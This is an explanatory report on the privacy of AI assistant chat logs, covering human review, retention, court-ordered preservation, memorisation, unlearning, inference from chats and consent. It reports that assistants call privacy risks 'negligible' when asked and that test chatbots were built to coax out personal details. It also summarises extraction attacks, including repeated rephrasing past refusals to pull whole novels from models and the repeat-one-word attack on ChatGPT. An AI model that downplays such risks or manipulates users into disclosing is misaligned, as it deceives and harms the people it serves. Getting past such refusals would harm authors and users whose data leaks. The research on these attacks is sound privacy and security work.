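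In some of the prompts Cox read, users asked ChatGPT to keep the matter to itself. A person who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably do not imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. Anthropic confirmed to the site that it too uses human review to improve its models, and Christakis found that all five providers in the February study reserve the right to have people read chats. Only Google warned users about this in the chat interface.

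Two ChatGPT users sued OpenAI later that month in a proposed class action, a case in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they allege that the company misled them about privacy, because strangers at outside firms review millions of conversations without users' consent. OpenAI can answer that its policies disclosed the practice. King and colleagues found in 2025 that OpenAI and Google both discussed human review and asked users not to enter information they would not want others to view. The users' complaint is stronger if a company must also tell people as they type. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, notes that Europe's highest court has placed the duty to inform people on the company that collects their data.

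In February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States for logged-in adults on the Free and Go plans. Personalisation is on by default, and if the memory feature is also on, OpenAI selects advertisements based partly on past chats and stored memories, though advertisers do not read the chats. OpenAI gave away Go for a year in India, so customers there who received this paid plan free may also see such advertisements if OpenAI extends the scheme to India. Google says that it does not use Gemini chats to show advertisements and will tell users clearly if that changes. All five companies in Christakis's comparison promise not to sell user data. Christakis accepts these promises as genuine but notes that customers usually cannot find out which suppliers handle their conversations.

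Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Machine Accused of Sharing Data With Meta, Google* (2026) reported that a complaint in a San Francisco federal court alleged that trackers on Perplexity's home page gave Meta and Google full access to users' conversations. Futurism's *Privacy Who?* later reported that the plaintiff in such a complaint had voluntarily dropped it. No court therefore tested the claim, and the withdrawal does not show that it was false.

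Courts can require a provider to keep logs that it had promised to delete. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 for training models on its articles, and it wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how often it reproduced those articles. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including temporary chats and consumer chats that users had erased. The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise. OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep those it had already preserved.

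Wang then ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million de-identified consumer conversations, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld that order in January 2026. OpenAI objected that almost all of the sample had nothing to do with the newspaper's articles. The judges relied on the removal of identifying details and on a protective order that limits who may see the logs. Stein also reasoned that ChatGPT users' words deserved less protection than telephone calls secretly recorded by investigators, because the users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI.

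King and colleagues judged in 2025 that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept at least some chats indefinitely, and that every company they studied kept some to investigate abuse or check quality. The longer a company keeps a log, the more time there is for a court or the police to request it, or for a thief to steal it.

### What deletion and opting out reach

By the time a customer changes her mind, her conversation may be in her visible history, the provider's back-end systems, a set of chats for reviewers and a training data set, and it may have slightly changed the weights of a finished model. The controls companies offer work well on her visible history and less well at each later stage.

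Perplexity lets her delete conversations, which it calls threads, one at a time or all at once. She can also close the account. According to Perplexity's *Account Deletion*, the company then erases the account and her personal data after 30 days unless she logs in before then. Uploaded files expire after 30 days by default. If she asks Perplexity to delete data for her, it will remove everything or nothing, so to erase only the conversations from one difficult month, she has to find and delete them herself.

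A customer who does none of this may leave a log behind for years. Perplexity states in Slack's app directory that it stores data indefinitely. That entry covers its Slack app, and the consumer service may work differently, but Perplexity's help pages on deletion and data collection give no automatic end date for consumer threads. An Airtel customer who stops using the app when her free year ends should probably assume that her conversations will remain until she removes them.

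Perplexity's promise to erase all personal data after an account closes seems to conflict with its statement that it cannot remove earlier training data. This may be because the company separates training data from accounts and no longer treats it as personal, though it does not say so.

Google is more open about this difficulty. Once a service provider's reviewers have looked at a chat, deleting it from the account doesn't delete their copy, because that copy is no longer connected to the account. Google keeps it for up to three years. Disconnecting the chat keeps reviewers from seeing the customer's name, but it also prevents Google from finding her chat when she asks for it back. Any company that de-identifies logs before training on them faces the same conflict, because the more thoroughly it cuts the link to a person, the less it can do for her if she withdraws consent.

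Anthropic removes a deleted conversation from the user's history at once and from its back-end systems within 30 days, unless it needs the data to enforce its policies or comply with the law. Christakis reports that turning off Anthropic's training setting keeps new chats out of training, but may not affect training already under way or existing models. Conversations flagged by Anthropic's safety checks remain available for safety research. According to Christakis, safety scores may persist for up to seven years.

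Timing therefore matters more than which button she presses. If she deletes a conversation before the company copies it into a training set, it cannot affect the model. If she deletes it a week later, it may already have been copied, and she cannot know because companies do not publish the dates on which they assemble training data. Google and OpenAI do not train on temporary chats, but she has to choose that option before she starts typing.

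### How a model can repeat its training data

Training usually leaves general patterns in a model's weights, such as how people phrase questions about medicines. Sometimes the model can also reproduce a particular passage from its training data word for word. Researchers call this "memorisation", and they use "extraction" for recovering such passages from a finished model.

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, 2022) defines a passage as extractable if it follows some opening text in the training data and the model, given that opening and always choosing the most probable next word, reproduces the passage exactly. Researchers can use this test to compare models. GPT-J, an open model, had memorised at least 1 per cent of its training data. The share of passages that could be extracted was higher for larger models, for passages that appeared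 more often in the data, and for longer openings.

The extraction of novels that Christakis describes worked in roughly this way:

1. The researchers typed the first words of a book and asked the model to continue.
2. If the model refused, they varied the request many times until one version got through.
3. They fed the model its own continuation and asked for more.
4. They compared the result with the published book.

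Grok 3 reproduced 70.3 per cent of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* with this method, somewhat less than Gemini 2.5. The researchers extracted nearly all of one novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards. A famous novel is an especially easy target, because the training data probably contains many copies and quotations of it.

An attacker who doesn't need a particular passage can extract training text without knowing how any of it begins. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini and colleagues generated a large quantity of text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and picked out passages that the model rated as suspiciously probable compared with a simpler measure of predictability. Of the 1,800 candidates they checked, 604 were verbatim training data, including names, phone numbers, email addresses and fragments of online chat, some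 of which appeared in only one document. In a 2023 study, Milad Nasr and colleagues got ChatGPT to release training text by asking it to repeat one word forever. It eventually stopped repeating the word and began printing other material, and about $200 worth of requests yielded more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages.

Nasr and colleagues extracted memorised text from a production model that OpenAI had already trained to behave as an assistant, so that training had hidden the text without removing it. But neither study targeted a particular person or recovered consumer chats. The woman who asked about sertraline wrote a few ordinary sentences once, and a model trained on billions of passages is unlikely to store them exactly. Jack Morris and colleagues estimated in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits of specific information per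 weight. When the training data exceeds that capacity, the model memorises less of each example and learns more of what the examples have in common.

Christakis thinks the risk is higher for text that is distinctive or that appears repeatedly. A novelist who pastes the same chapter into forty conversations for editing gives the provider forty near-copies of a passage that exists nowhere else. Providers can reduce this risk by removing duplicates before training. Katherine Lee and colleagues found in 2021 that models trained this way produced memorised text about a tenth as often. Filters can also remove personal details before training or block long verbatim passages in replies. Differential privacy, a training method that adds random noise, mathematically limits how much any single record can influence the weights, though the noise usually makes the model less capable. Companies rarely say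 which of these methods they apply to consumer chats, and no company in Christakis's study guarantees that a model will not reproduce those chats.

Asking the assistant does not settle the matter, because models often give inaccurate accounts of their makers' practices. Christakis put the question to all five assistants, using the example of a researcher with unpublished ideas. Each began by calling the risk very low or negligible, then named training as the main way the ideas might reach someone else. Christakis therefore treats the answers as evidence of what users are told and takes the facts from the companies' documents.

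### Taking a conversation out of a trained model

Once a provider finds a conversation in a training set, it can delete it in seconds. It cannot remove the conversation from a trained model's weights in the same way, because the conversation is not stored in any one place. Training on each passage slightly changes a very large number of weights, and millions of other passages change the same ones.

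The only sure method is to retrain the model from the beginning without the passage. For the largest models, that takes months and costs far more than any company would spend on one person's request. In *Machine Unlearning* (2019), Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed dividing the training data into separate portions, training a small model on each, and combining the models' answers. Removing a record then requires retraining only the model whose portion contains it, so with twenty portions, retraining takes about a twentieth of the computation. The drawback is that each model learns from much less data, which usually makes the combined system weaker.

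The Allen Institute for AI has built language models on a related principle. Each owner's data trains a separate part of the model, which the operator can later leave out. King and colleagues mention these as models in which data owners can decide when their data is active. This approach suits a publisher or a hospital with a large collection. Nobody has made it work for hundreds of millions of people who each contribute a few conversations, and a separate part for each of them would be impractical.

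Other methods, known as approximate unlearning, adjust the existing model's weights so that it becomes unlikely to produce the unwanted material. Researchers have found it hard to tell whether this removes the information or only keeps it out of the model's output. In 2024, Pratyush Maini and colleagues built a test called TOFU, in which they trained a model on twenty questions and answers about each of 200 authors. They had invented the authors, so the model could not have learned about them elsewhere. They then tried to make it forget some of them and compared the result with a model that had never been trained on those authors. None of the standard methods they tried produced a close match.

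Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found a more practical weakness the same year. Companies often round a model's weights to fewer digits to make it cheaper to run. Zhang and colleagues did this to models that had gone through unlearning. Before rounding, the models that were still useful after unlearning retained about 21 per cent of the material they were meant to have lost. Afterwards, they retained about 83 per cent. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding them restored most of the material.

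These experiments used smaller models than the ones behind today's assistants, and methods have continued to develop since. Approximate unlearning can still help stop a model from reciting a known passage, such as a phone number that a person has found in its replies. But it cannot yet give a customer who withdraws her consent reasonable confidence that her information is gone, as deletion does elsewhere. Companies mostly offer to leave her chats out of later training runs, so the chats stop affecting their models when they retire the current ones.

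The US Federal Trade Commission has gone further with three companies, requiring them to delete both people's personal information and the algorithms they had built with it. One was the company formerly called Weight Watchers, which had collected children's health data. King and colleagues reported in 2025 that the commission had taken no such action against a developer of large language models.

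## What does a conversation log reveal that a search history does not?

How much it matters that a company keeps a conversation, or cannot remove it from a model, depends on what someone could learn from it. People typed private worries into search engines long before they had AI assistants, so search history is the baseline for comparison. One well-known case shows how much a search history can reveal.

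In August 2006, the American internet company AOL published some 20 million searches that 650,000 of its users had made over three months. According to Time, AOL had replaced each username with a random number, but it used the same number for all of one person's searches, so anyone could read them together. Barbaro and Zeller (2006) did so for the New York Times in *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749*. User 4417749 had searched for "numb fingers", "60 single men" and "dog that urinates on everything", none of which identifies anybody, but she had also looked for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, several people called Arnold, and homes sold in one subdivision of Gwinnett County. The searches led the reporters to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, who recognised them when a reporter read part of the list to her, according to the account quoted in a security blog's post,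 *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data* (2006).

AOL took the file down within days, but people had already copied it. Jesdanun (2006), in *Privacy breach spurs AOL shake-up*, reported that the searches included Social Security numbers and medical conditions, that AOL's chief technology officer had left, and that the company had fired two other employees. AOL had a respectable reason for the release. In *The Curse of Dimensionality*, written for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, AOL's first chief privacy officer recalls that academic researchers badly wanted the data to study human behaviour. The legal scholar Ohm (2009), in *Broken Promises of Privacy*, argued that nearly all privacy law overestimated how well anonymisation protects people, because researchers can often identify people in anonymised data.

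Searches can be intimate too. The extract in *The NY Times puts a face on one of AOL's victims* (2006) shows that one AOL user searched for "depression and medical leave" and another for "fear that spouse contemplating cheating". Searches can also mislead, because people don't always search about themselves. Arnold often looked up her friends' illnesses, so anyone who took her searches as a description of her own health would have wrongly concluded that she had those illnesses.

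### One search and one conversation

Suppose the woman whose doctor put her on sertraline had used a search engine. She would probably have typed something like "sertraline ibuprofen" and clicked on a result. The search company would have the words, the time, her approximate location and the link she chose. Someone reading that entry could guess little more than that she or someone close to her takes an antidepressant.

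Her conversation with the assistant also shows that the prescription is her own, and it includes the bad back, the new job and the lack of insurance. She had good reason to mention all this, because the assistant can give a better answer with the details. People have much less reason to explain themselves to a search engine.

An assistant can also ask questions that draw out more information. If it asks a user how she has been sleeping, she may reply that she lies awake because her husband drinks and they argue about money. The log then also describes her husband, who may have no account with the provider and may not know about the conversation. Her search history could include many searches about insomnia without recording any of this.

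Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, found signs that follow-up questions lead people to disclose more. They studied complete ChatGPT histories donated by 300 people in the United States and four European countries. Conversations contained personal data about 60 per cent of the time when the person took up a question or suggestion from ChatGPT, and about 40 per cent of the time when the person ignored a suggestion. Long conversations give people more opportunity both to take up suggestions and to disclose personal data, so these figures do not prove that follow-up questions cause the extra disclosure. People followed a suggestion in about 11 per cent of conversations before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the share later rose to almost half.

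Experiments give better evidence about cause. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) tested chatbots designed to extract personal details and compared the most successful designs with an ordinary form. The chatbots obtained much more detailed information. About 40 people used each of these designs, and no mainstream assistant is designed for this purpose, so the result is best read as showing what conversation can draw out when a designer wants it to. In a longer experiment, *Tailored to you* (2026), people whose assistant remembered earlier chats shared more opinions and personal experiences than the control group.

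The woman states in her log that she takes sertraline. A reader can infer from her question about insurance that she probably lives in the United States, although she never mentions a country. A reader could also wrongly infer, for instance, that she has depression, when her doctor prescribed the drug for panic attacks. Researchers have measured direct statements, inferences and false inferences, and the comparison with search differs for each.

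### What people state about themselves

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, made what they describe as the first direct comparison of chats and search histories from the same people. In February 2026 they paid people on Clickworker, a site for small online jobs, to donate their entire ChatGPT history and answer a survey. After excluding people with very short histories, they had 1,057 donors: 456 in India, 206 in Nigeria, 205 in Brazil and 190 in Pakistan. Of the Indian donors, 212 also gave their Google searches, YouTube searches and YouTube viewing history, and answered questions about religion, education, income and voting. The researchers also collected data on caste but did not test whether a model could infer it, because they feared legitimizing automated caste profiling.

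They first used Llama 3.3, a language model from Meta that anyone can download, to flag messages in which people gave information about themselves. It flagged 428,865 of 1,242,109 messages, or 34.5 per cent. Jobs and education accounted for a quarter of these, followed by lifestyle and habits, mood and personality, and location. The person's age was the main subject of 1.5 per cent, and their gender of 0.3 per cent. About 3 per cent of the Indian donors' flagged messages contained account credentials, a higher share than in the other three countries.

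The typical donor first disclosed something personal within the first 14 per cent of their history. On average, the first half of a person's history contained 52 per cent of the flagged messages, about what a steady rate of disclosure would produce, so people did not become more careful over time.

The 34.5 per cent figure is probably too high. The researchers told the model to assume that each question concerned the user unless the message clearly indicated otherwise, so a question asked for a friend could count. The model also classified a remark about blocking advertisements in a web browser as "lifestyle and habits". And the percentage covers every donated message, including those from people the researchers later excluded.

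Karnam and colleagues used a definition based on European data protection law and found personal data in 22 per cent of exchanges and 35 per cent of conversations. Their labelling model agreed with human judges 79 per cent of the time on this task. The most common kinds of personal data were locations, details about family and friends, and health. Details about family and friends were almost as common as locations, so the logs of these 300 people also describe many more people who never donated any data.

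How much people disclosed depended on what they used ChatGPT for. The researchers sorted each exchange by whether the person treated ChatGPT as an adviser, an assistant carrying out a task, or a companion. Personal data appeared in more than 35 per cent of companion exchanges and in 18 to 20 per cent of the others. Companion exchanges made up about a seventh of the total, but over a third of voice exchanges.

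More than half of the conversations about mental health, physical health (51 per cent), job searches and email drafting contained personal data. A person who wants a covering letter has to supply a career history, and someone who asks for help with an awkward email to a colleague will usually describe the colleague. Someone who claims a bundled assistant only for office work can therefore still fill its log with personal information.

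Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, examined 179,057 conversations from the same 1,057 donors and found personal health information in about one in five. They reported that 21.31 per cent contained it and 78.87 per cent did not, but the two counts together exceed the number of conversations by 337. The breakdowns by level of risk and by gender both give 37,828 health conversations, or 21.13 per cent, which is probably the correct figure.

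Much of this material was mild. In roughly 40 per cent of the health conversations, the most sensitive detail was an age, gender or occupation given as background to a question. About another quarter concerned diet, exercise, sleep or supplements, and 16 per cent described symptoms. More serious material was less common but still plentiful. About 8 per cent disclosed a stigmatised condition, such as a mental illness or a sexually transmitted infection, and a similar share named a hospital or doctor. The model detected a medical record number or similar direct identifier in 632 conversations.

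### What a model can infer from chats and from searches

To compare the records, Zaman and Garimella asked Llama 3.3 to guess facts about each of the 212 Indian donors from one kind of history at a time. They checked the guesses against the survey and scored them with a measure called weighted F1.

For each group of people, precision is the share of the model's guesses for that group that are right, and recall is the share of the group's members that the model finds. In the researchers' larger test on all 1,057 donors, the model labelled 237 people as women, and 181 of them were, which gives a precision of 0.76. The donors included 360 women, so its recall was 181 out of 360, or 0.50. The F1 score combines the two:

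F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F1 score was 0.61 for women and 0.84 for men, whom the model recognised far more reliably. The weighted F1, which averages the two scores in proportion to the size of each group (360 women and 697 men), was 0.76. A perfect set of guesses would score 1.

The scores for the 212 Indian donors are below, with the best in each row in bold.

| Attribute | ChatGPT | Google Search | YouTube searches | YouTube viewing |
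|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | **0.54** | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Education | **0.78** | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Voting preference | **0.52** | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Gender | 0.88 | **0.90** | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Monthly income | 0.56 | **0.62** | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Religion | 0.71 | 0.75 | **0.83** | 0.72 |

Chats were the best guide to age, education and voting preference, and searches were the best guide to gender, religion and income, so chats do not simply reveal more than searches. Some searches leave little doubt about the user. Someone who looks up "namaz ka tarika" (how to perform Islamic prayer) on YouTube is probably Muslim, and searches for bridal wear and skincare products are strong hints about gender. In chats, such clues are scattered among requests for help with code or essays.

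The differences between chats and searches are also less certain than they look in the table. The group contained 174 men and only 38 women. Google searches beat chats on gender because the model identified about 23 of the women from their searches and about 20 from their chats. A model that labeled everybody a man would have scored 0.74. Similarly, if four in five donors were Hindu, as in India as a whole, guessing "Hindu" every time would score about 0.71 on religion, the same score the chats produced. With 212 people, a gap of 0.05 in either direction could easily be chance.

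The comparison may also have put the chats at a disadvantage. The researchers removed messages in which people explicitly described themselves, such as those beginning "As a 25 year old woman", but they don't mention doing the same for the searches. A provider with the full log would have those messages too.

The researchers needed true answers to check the guesses against, so all six attributes are things a survey can ask about. Such a survey does not ask whether someone is thinking of leaving her husband or has hidden a debt from her parents. People tell an assistant these things to get advice, and this is probably the biggest difference between what a log and a search history reveal, but nobody has compared the two records on it.

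A Jio customer who uses Gemini through a long-standing Google account may have years of searches and YouTube viewing in the same account as their chats. Zaman and Garimella tested each kind of record separately, so their scores do not measure how much a model could infer from all of them together.

### After redaction

Companies and researchers often treat conversations as safe to share once they have redacted names and explicit personal details. Zaman and Garimella tested that assumption on the histories of all 1,057 donors:

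1. Llama 3.3 read every message and flagged those in which people stated their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. "I am a single mom of two" would go, and "How do I pay my loan?" would stay.
2. The researchers discarded the flagged messages.
3. The same model read what remained and guessed each person's age group, gender and country, starting with the first 5 per cent of the history and adding 5 per cent at a time.

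Given the full redacted histories, the language model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23. A simpler program that the researchers trained on word frequencies, writing style and topics scored 0.52, 0.64 and 0.48, so the language model did much better on country but only slightly better on age.

It scored 0.70 for country and 0.71 for gender using only the first 5 per cent of each history. The median donor had written 427 messages, so 5 per cent would be about twenty, perhaps a few days' use for someone who has just claimed a free year.

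The country score needs careful interpretation, partly because Brazilians mostly write in Portuguese, which immediately identifies them among these four countries. The paper is also inconsistent about whether its software removed place names, as the introduction describes, or only counted them, as the methods section describes. If place names remained, questions that mention them, such as one about buses in Lagos, would explain part of the result. A company's own filter might remove more or less than the researchers did. OpenAI's public filter, for example, targets private addresses and would probably leave a mention of a city, a currency or a national exam.

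Guessing that someone is a young Indian man also does not identify him, since tens of millions of people fit that description. The reporters who found Thelma Arnold relied on a surname, a town and a housing subdivision. Redacting place names as well as people's names would remove those clues. Such redaction protects better against identification than against inference. But inference can still help identify someone, because a reader who has inferred a person's age, gender and occupation needs only one unusual detail, such as a rare illness or a small employer, to narrow the possibilities to a few people.

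These inferences require access to the log, not a model that memorised anyone's chats during training. The provider has that access, and human reviewers, courts or thieves may obtain it. Zaman and Garimella measured what a reader with this access could do, but did not observe any company doing it.

A single conversation can be enough to reveal some personal information. Wang, Keedy and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), using artificial conversations to avoid exposing real patients. They took 240 profiles from an American national health survey, each with 21 facts such as age, occupation and whether the person had received counselling. Anthropic's Claude played each person in a chat with an OpenAI model, and was told to treat personal information as private and avoid volunteering it. An OpenAI model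 then read only the conversation and made up to three guesses about each fact.

On average it guessed about 7 of the 21 facts correctly on its first try, and 8.5 if any of its three guesses counted. In 239 of the 240 conversations it recovered at least one of six sensitive facts about mental health. In the worst case it worked out 15 facts, including that the person was a 43-year-old married woman with a child who treated patients in a hospital, had anxiety and depression, and had received counselling in the past year but was no longer receiving it. The most distressed of the invented patients gave away no more than the others, and the length of the conversation made little difference.

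The mental health result is less surprising, because anyone who seeks support for low mood reveals something about her mood. Some of the facts are also easy to guess. The survey's distress scale has three levels, so three guesses must include the right one, and whether someone is in counselling is a yes-or-no question. Wang and colleagues also compared the artificial patients' conversations with transcripts of real counselling sessions. Both revealed about nine of the 21 facts on average, but different ones. The artificial patients indicated how severely depressed they were in 86 per cent of conversations, against 27 per cent of real sessions, while their sex was apparent in 25 per cent, against 86 per cent. The researchers conclude that they probably overestimated the exposure of mental health and underestimated that of ordinary biographical facts, which may matter more to someone who worries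 about identification.

Assistants can also reveal private facts by implication in the messages they write. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) had models answer routine requests, such as hotel bookings, for invented users whose saved memories included a sensitive fact. When told to protect the user's privacy, three recent models named the fact in fewer than 1 per cent of cases, but a separate model could still infer it from their replies in 16 to 25 per cent, for instance when a reply asked for a refrigerator for medicines and a low-sugar breakfast.

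### Wrong inferences

The model's mistakes in the redaction test followed a pattern. It mistook 165 of the 360 women for men, but 56 of the 697 men for women. It correctly identified the country of 95 per cent of the Indian donors and 53 per cent of the Pakistani donors. It named a country outside the four in the study 124 times, and 113 of those times it chose the United States or Britain. It put none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age group.

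Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the short explanations the model gave with its guesses and found four stereotypes. The model treated technical subjects as a sign of being a man, technical skill as a sign of living in the West, fluent English as a sign of being American, and an interest in current technology as a sign of youth. For example, it guessed that an older person who discussed 3D modelling software was in a younger age group. A model's explanation does not always match the process that produced its answer, so the explanations alone would be weak evidence, but the model's errors also match these stereotypes.

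More data did not reliably correct the mistakes. The model correctly classified 46 per cent of the women from a quarter of their history and 50 per cent from all of it. Its accuracy in placing Brazilians fell from 94 per cent with the first quarter of their history to 81 per cent with all of it. Such a model could therefore still classify a woman who writes software in Lahore as an American man after she had used an assistant for a year.

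A wrong guess conceals her country from that reader, but a company that chose advertisements, prices or job offers based on the guess would still be treating her according to her conversations, and doing it badly. The researchers describe two harms. People who fit the stereotypes lose their privacy, and people who do not fit them end up with a false description. Whether users mind a correct guess more than a wrong one is a separate question.

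Researchers who measure logs can make similar mistakes. Zaman and Hoque instructed their model to treat any symptom, drug or test result as the user's own unless the user explicitly said otherwise. Some of the 37,828 health conversations must therefore concern somebody's child, parent or neighbour, just as some of Arnold's searches concerned her friends. Conversations should be less prone to this confusion than searches because people often say whom they are asking for, but when they don't, the log doesn't show who is ill.

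An assistant's memory can make a passing remark look permanent. Zaman and Hoque also examined 7,051 memory entries that ChatGPT had saved for 766 of the donors. For 95 per cent of the entries, the message just before did not ask ChatGPT to remember anything. The researchers searched for phrases such as "remember this" in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, so they may have missed requests phrased differently, but probably too few to change the overall finding. The disagreement between their two measures of health content is more serious, because 41 per cent of the entries contained health information by one measure, while only 18 per cent had a risk score above the level that means no personal health data.

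The researchers give the example of a question about a cough that becomes an entry stating that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough". The entry remains even if the cough clears up in a week. Until recently, a ChatGPT user could open the list of entries and delete that one. By September 2026, OpenAI had replaced the list by default with a summary that does not show individual entries, though users could switch back. An inference that someone else draws from the log appears in neither the list nor the summary, so the person it describes cannot correct it.

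## Does accepting an assistant through a phone plan amount to consent?

When an Airtel customer claims Perplexity Pro, the offer in her app changes to "Redeemed", and Perplexity may train on what she writes until she switches training off. She has accepted the offer, but whether she has consented to the training depends on what consent requires. Philosophers and lawyers worked out most of the requirements before AI assistants existed, often with patients and hospital forms in mind.

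### What turns an acceptance into consent

Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), distinguished two senses of consent. In the first, a person consents by completing whatever procedure an institution requires, such as signing a form. In the second, she autonomously authorises something, which means she gives permission intentionally, with substantial understanding and free of other people's control. A patient who signs a surgical form without reading it has consented only in the first sense. A mature teenager who understands an operation and wants it may consent fully in the second sense, although her signature is not legally valid.

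The standard requires only substantial understanding, so people can realistically meet it. A patient doesn't need to know as much as her surgeon, but she has to understand the facts that matter to her decision and realise that she is giving permission.

Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill observe in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007) that people agree to something under a particular description of it. Someone can want to buy the house on the corner without wanting to buy a house with dry rot, even if they are the same house. Consent likewise does not pass automatically from one description of an act to another, or from an act to its consequences. A customer who agrees to "help improve the service" has not thereby agreed that a contractor may read about her marriage, even if that is how the company improves the service.

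Manson and O'Neill treat consent as a waiver, by which a person sets aside a particular claim on others, such as the claim that nobody may cut her open. Whoever asks for the waiver has to make clear which claim it covers. Manson and O'Neill do not require doctors or companies to describe everything, because no description is complete and a very long one communicates less.

*The Pathologies of Digital Consent* (2019), by the law professors Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, describes three ways consent can be defective. It can be unwitting, when people do not understand the agreement, the technology or the possible consequences. It can be coerced, when refusing would mean losing something they can't easily do without. And it can come from someone who lacks the capacity to give it, such as a young child. Richards and Hartzog think consent works best when people face a choice rarely, can easily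 imagine the harm, and have a reason to take the decision seriously. A customer claims a bundle only once, which meets the first condition. But she will find it hard to imagine how a question she types tonight could affect a model next year, and she has little reason to think carefully before accepting a gift.

Daniel Solove, also a law professor, doubted in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013) that people could protect their privacy by making better choices one at a time. Even a careful person deals with too many companies to manage her privacy with each one. Harm also often comes from combining facts that seemed trivial when she disclosed them. When she decides whether to mention a bad back, she can't foresee what someone might infer from that remark and four hundred others. Solove called the problem a dilemma because he was also wary of rules that override people's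 choices and so remove options that some people want.

These accounts yield a short test for consent, and designers of consent screens work with a similar list. *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (Ma, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) cites a definition of consent as voluntary, informed, revertible, specific and unburdensome.

- Disclosure: did the company tell her the facts that matter, at a point where she could use them?
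- Understanding: did she grasp them, and know that she was giving permission?
- Voluntariness: could she refuse without losing something she needs, and without anyone manipulating her?
- Specificity: did she agree to this use, as distinct from the service as a whole?
- Revocability: can she change her mind with real effect?

Revocability matters more for a log than for an operation, because a company can go on using the log for years after she agreed.

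### What an Airtel customer hears before she accepts

A woman who runs a tailoring shop in Nagpur and has never used an AI assistant might claim the free year in August 2025. Over the next few months, she might ask Perplexity how to word a demand to a customer who hasn't paid, what her father's blood sugar readings mean, and whether she can withdraw her guarantee on her brother's loan.

She probably heard of the offer from a text message. The Secretariat reported that Airtel's message began, "The magic of AI, now in your hands!" Neither that line nor Airtel's FAQ page mentions what happens to conversations. That information was in the policies linked from Perplexity's sign-up page, and Perplexity can fairly argue that an adult can follow a link.

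People who do follow such links often find vague wording. King and colleagues criticise companies for writing that they "may" train on chats, and conclude that a company does so unless it explicitly rules it out. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) compares the service terms of six assistants, not including Perplexity. Five providers state in those terms that they use conversations for training. Google states it in its privacy policy instead, and the researchers found no link to that policy in the terms. A Jio customer could therefore have read all of Google's terms of service without learning about training.

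The tailor's case is weak on disclosure because the companies published the facts where she would find them only if she already suspected they existed.

### How much people understand

No researcher has published a study of what customers understood when they claimed an assistant through a phone plan. The evidence comes from people who joined other online services or who chose an assistant for themselves.

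Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch invented a social network called NameDrop for *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018) and asked 543 American students to sign up. At normal speed, the privacy policy took about 30 minutes to read and the terms of service about 15. About three-quarters of the students skipped the privacy policy by choosing a "quick join" option, and the rest spent an average of 73 seconds on it. The average time on the terms was 51 seconds. The terms included clauses that let NameDrop share data with employers and the US National Security Agency, and take the user's first-born child as payment. Ninety-eight per cent of the students missed these clauses, and 93 per cent accepted the terms.

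The students may have sensibly assumed that nobody could enforce an outrageous term. People who don't read a policy may also know something about the company from the news or friends. Still, the experiment shows that a click gives a company almost no evidence of what the person knows.

Ma and colleagues tested whether presenting a privacy policy differently helps people understand it. They asked 293 parents to imagine that their child wanted a learning app, and made them scroll through its entire privacy policy. Some parents saw plain text, while others saw highlighted passages, plain-language notes, short timed sections or a recap in seven slides. They then took a six-question quiz, which required five right answers to pass. The slide recap had the highest pass rate on the first attempt, at 41.7 per cent, but none of the designs did significantly better than plain text in the statistical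 tests.

In three of the six groups, parents could consent whatever their score, and 97.3 per cent of those who had failed the quiz did so. The researchers had shown them the right answers before they decided, so they had some information. They may have found the terms acceptable, or they may just have wanted to finish. In the other groups, parents who failed had to review the policy and try again, and 66.4 per cent of them improved. Requiring a review and another attempt can therefore improve understanding, but it adds a few minutes to what most sign-up pages take.

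In the most detailed survey of assistant users, a British study called *Hoovered up as a data point* (2025), Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues questioned 211 people who used an assistant at least monthly. They did not mention privacy when recruiting them. Only 28.9 per cent had known that they could opt out of training, and 7.1 per cent had done so. Shown a mock settings page, 54 per cent correctly said that opting out would stop future training but not remove what the model had already learned. Another 36 per cent thought it would do both, and 10 per cent thought it would do nothing. One participant wrote, "you're not sure what you're even being asked permission for".

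Some of the survey answers support the companies' case. Of the participants, 75.8 per cent had already heard that companies train on chats, and 73.9 per cent were slightly concerned about it or not concerned at all. Training worried them least of the ten practices and risks in the survey. But only 39.8 per cent had heard that a company's staff might read chats, and Malki and colleagues suspect that many people took "training" to mean ordinary product improvement. People who are unconcerned about training in that sense may have no view on the rest of what it involves.

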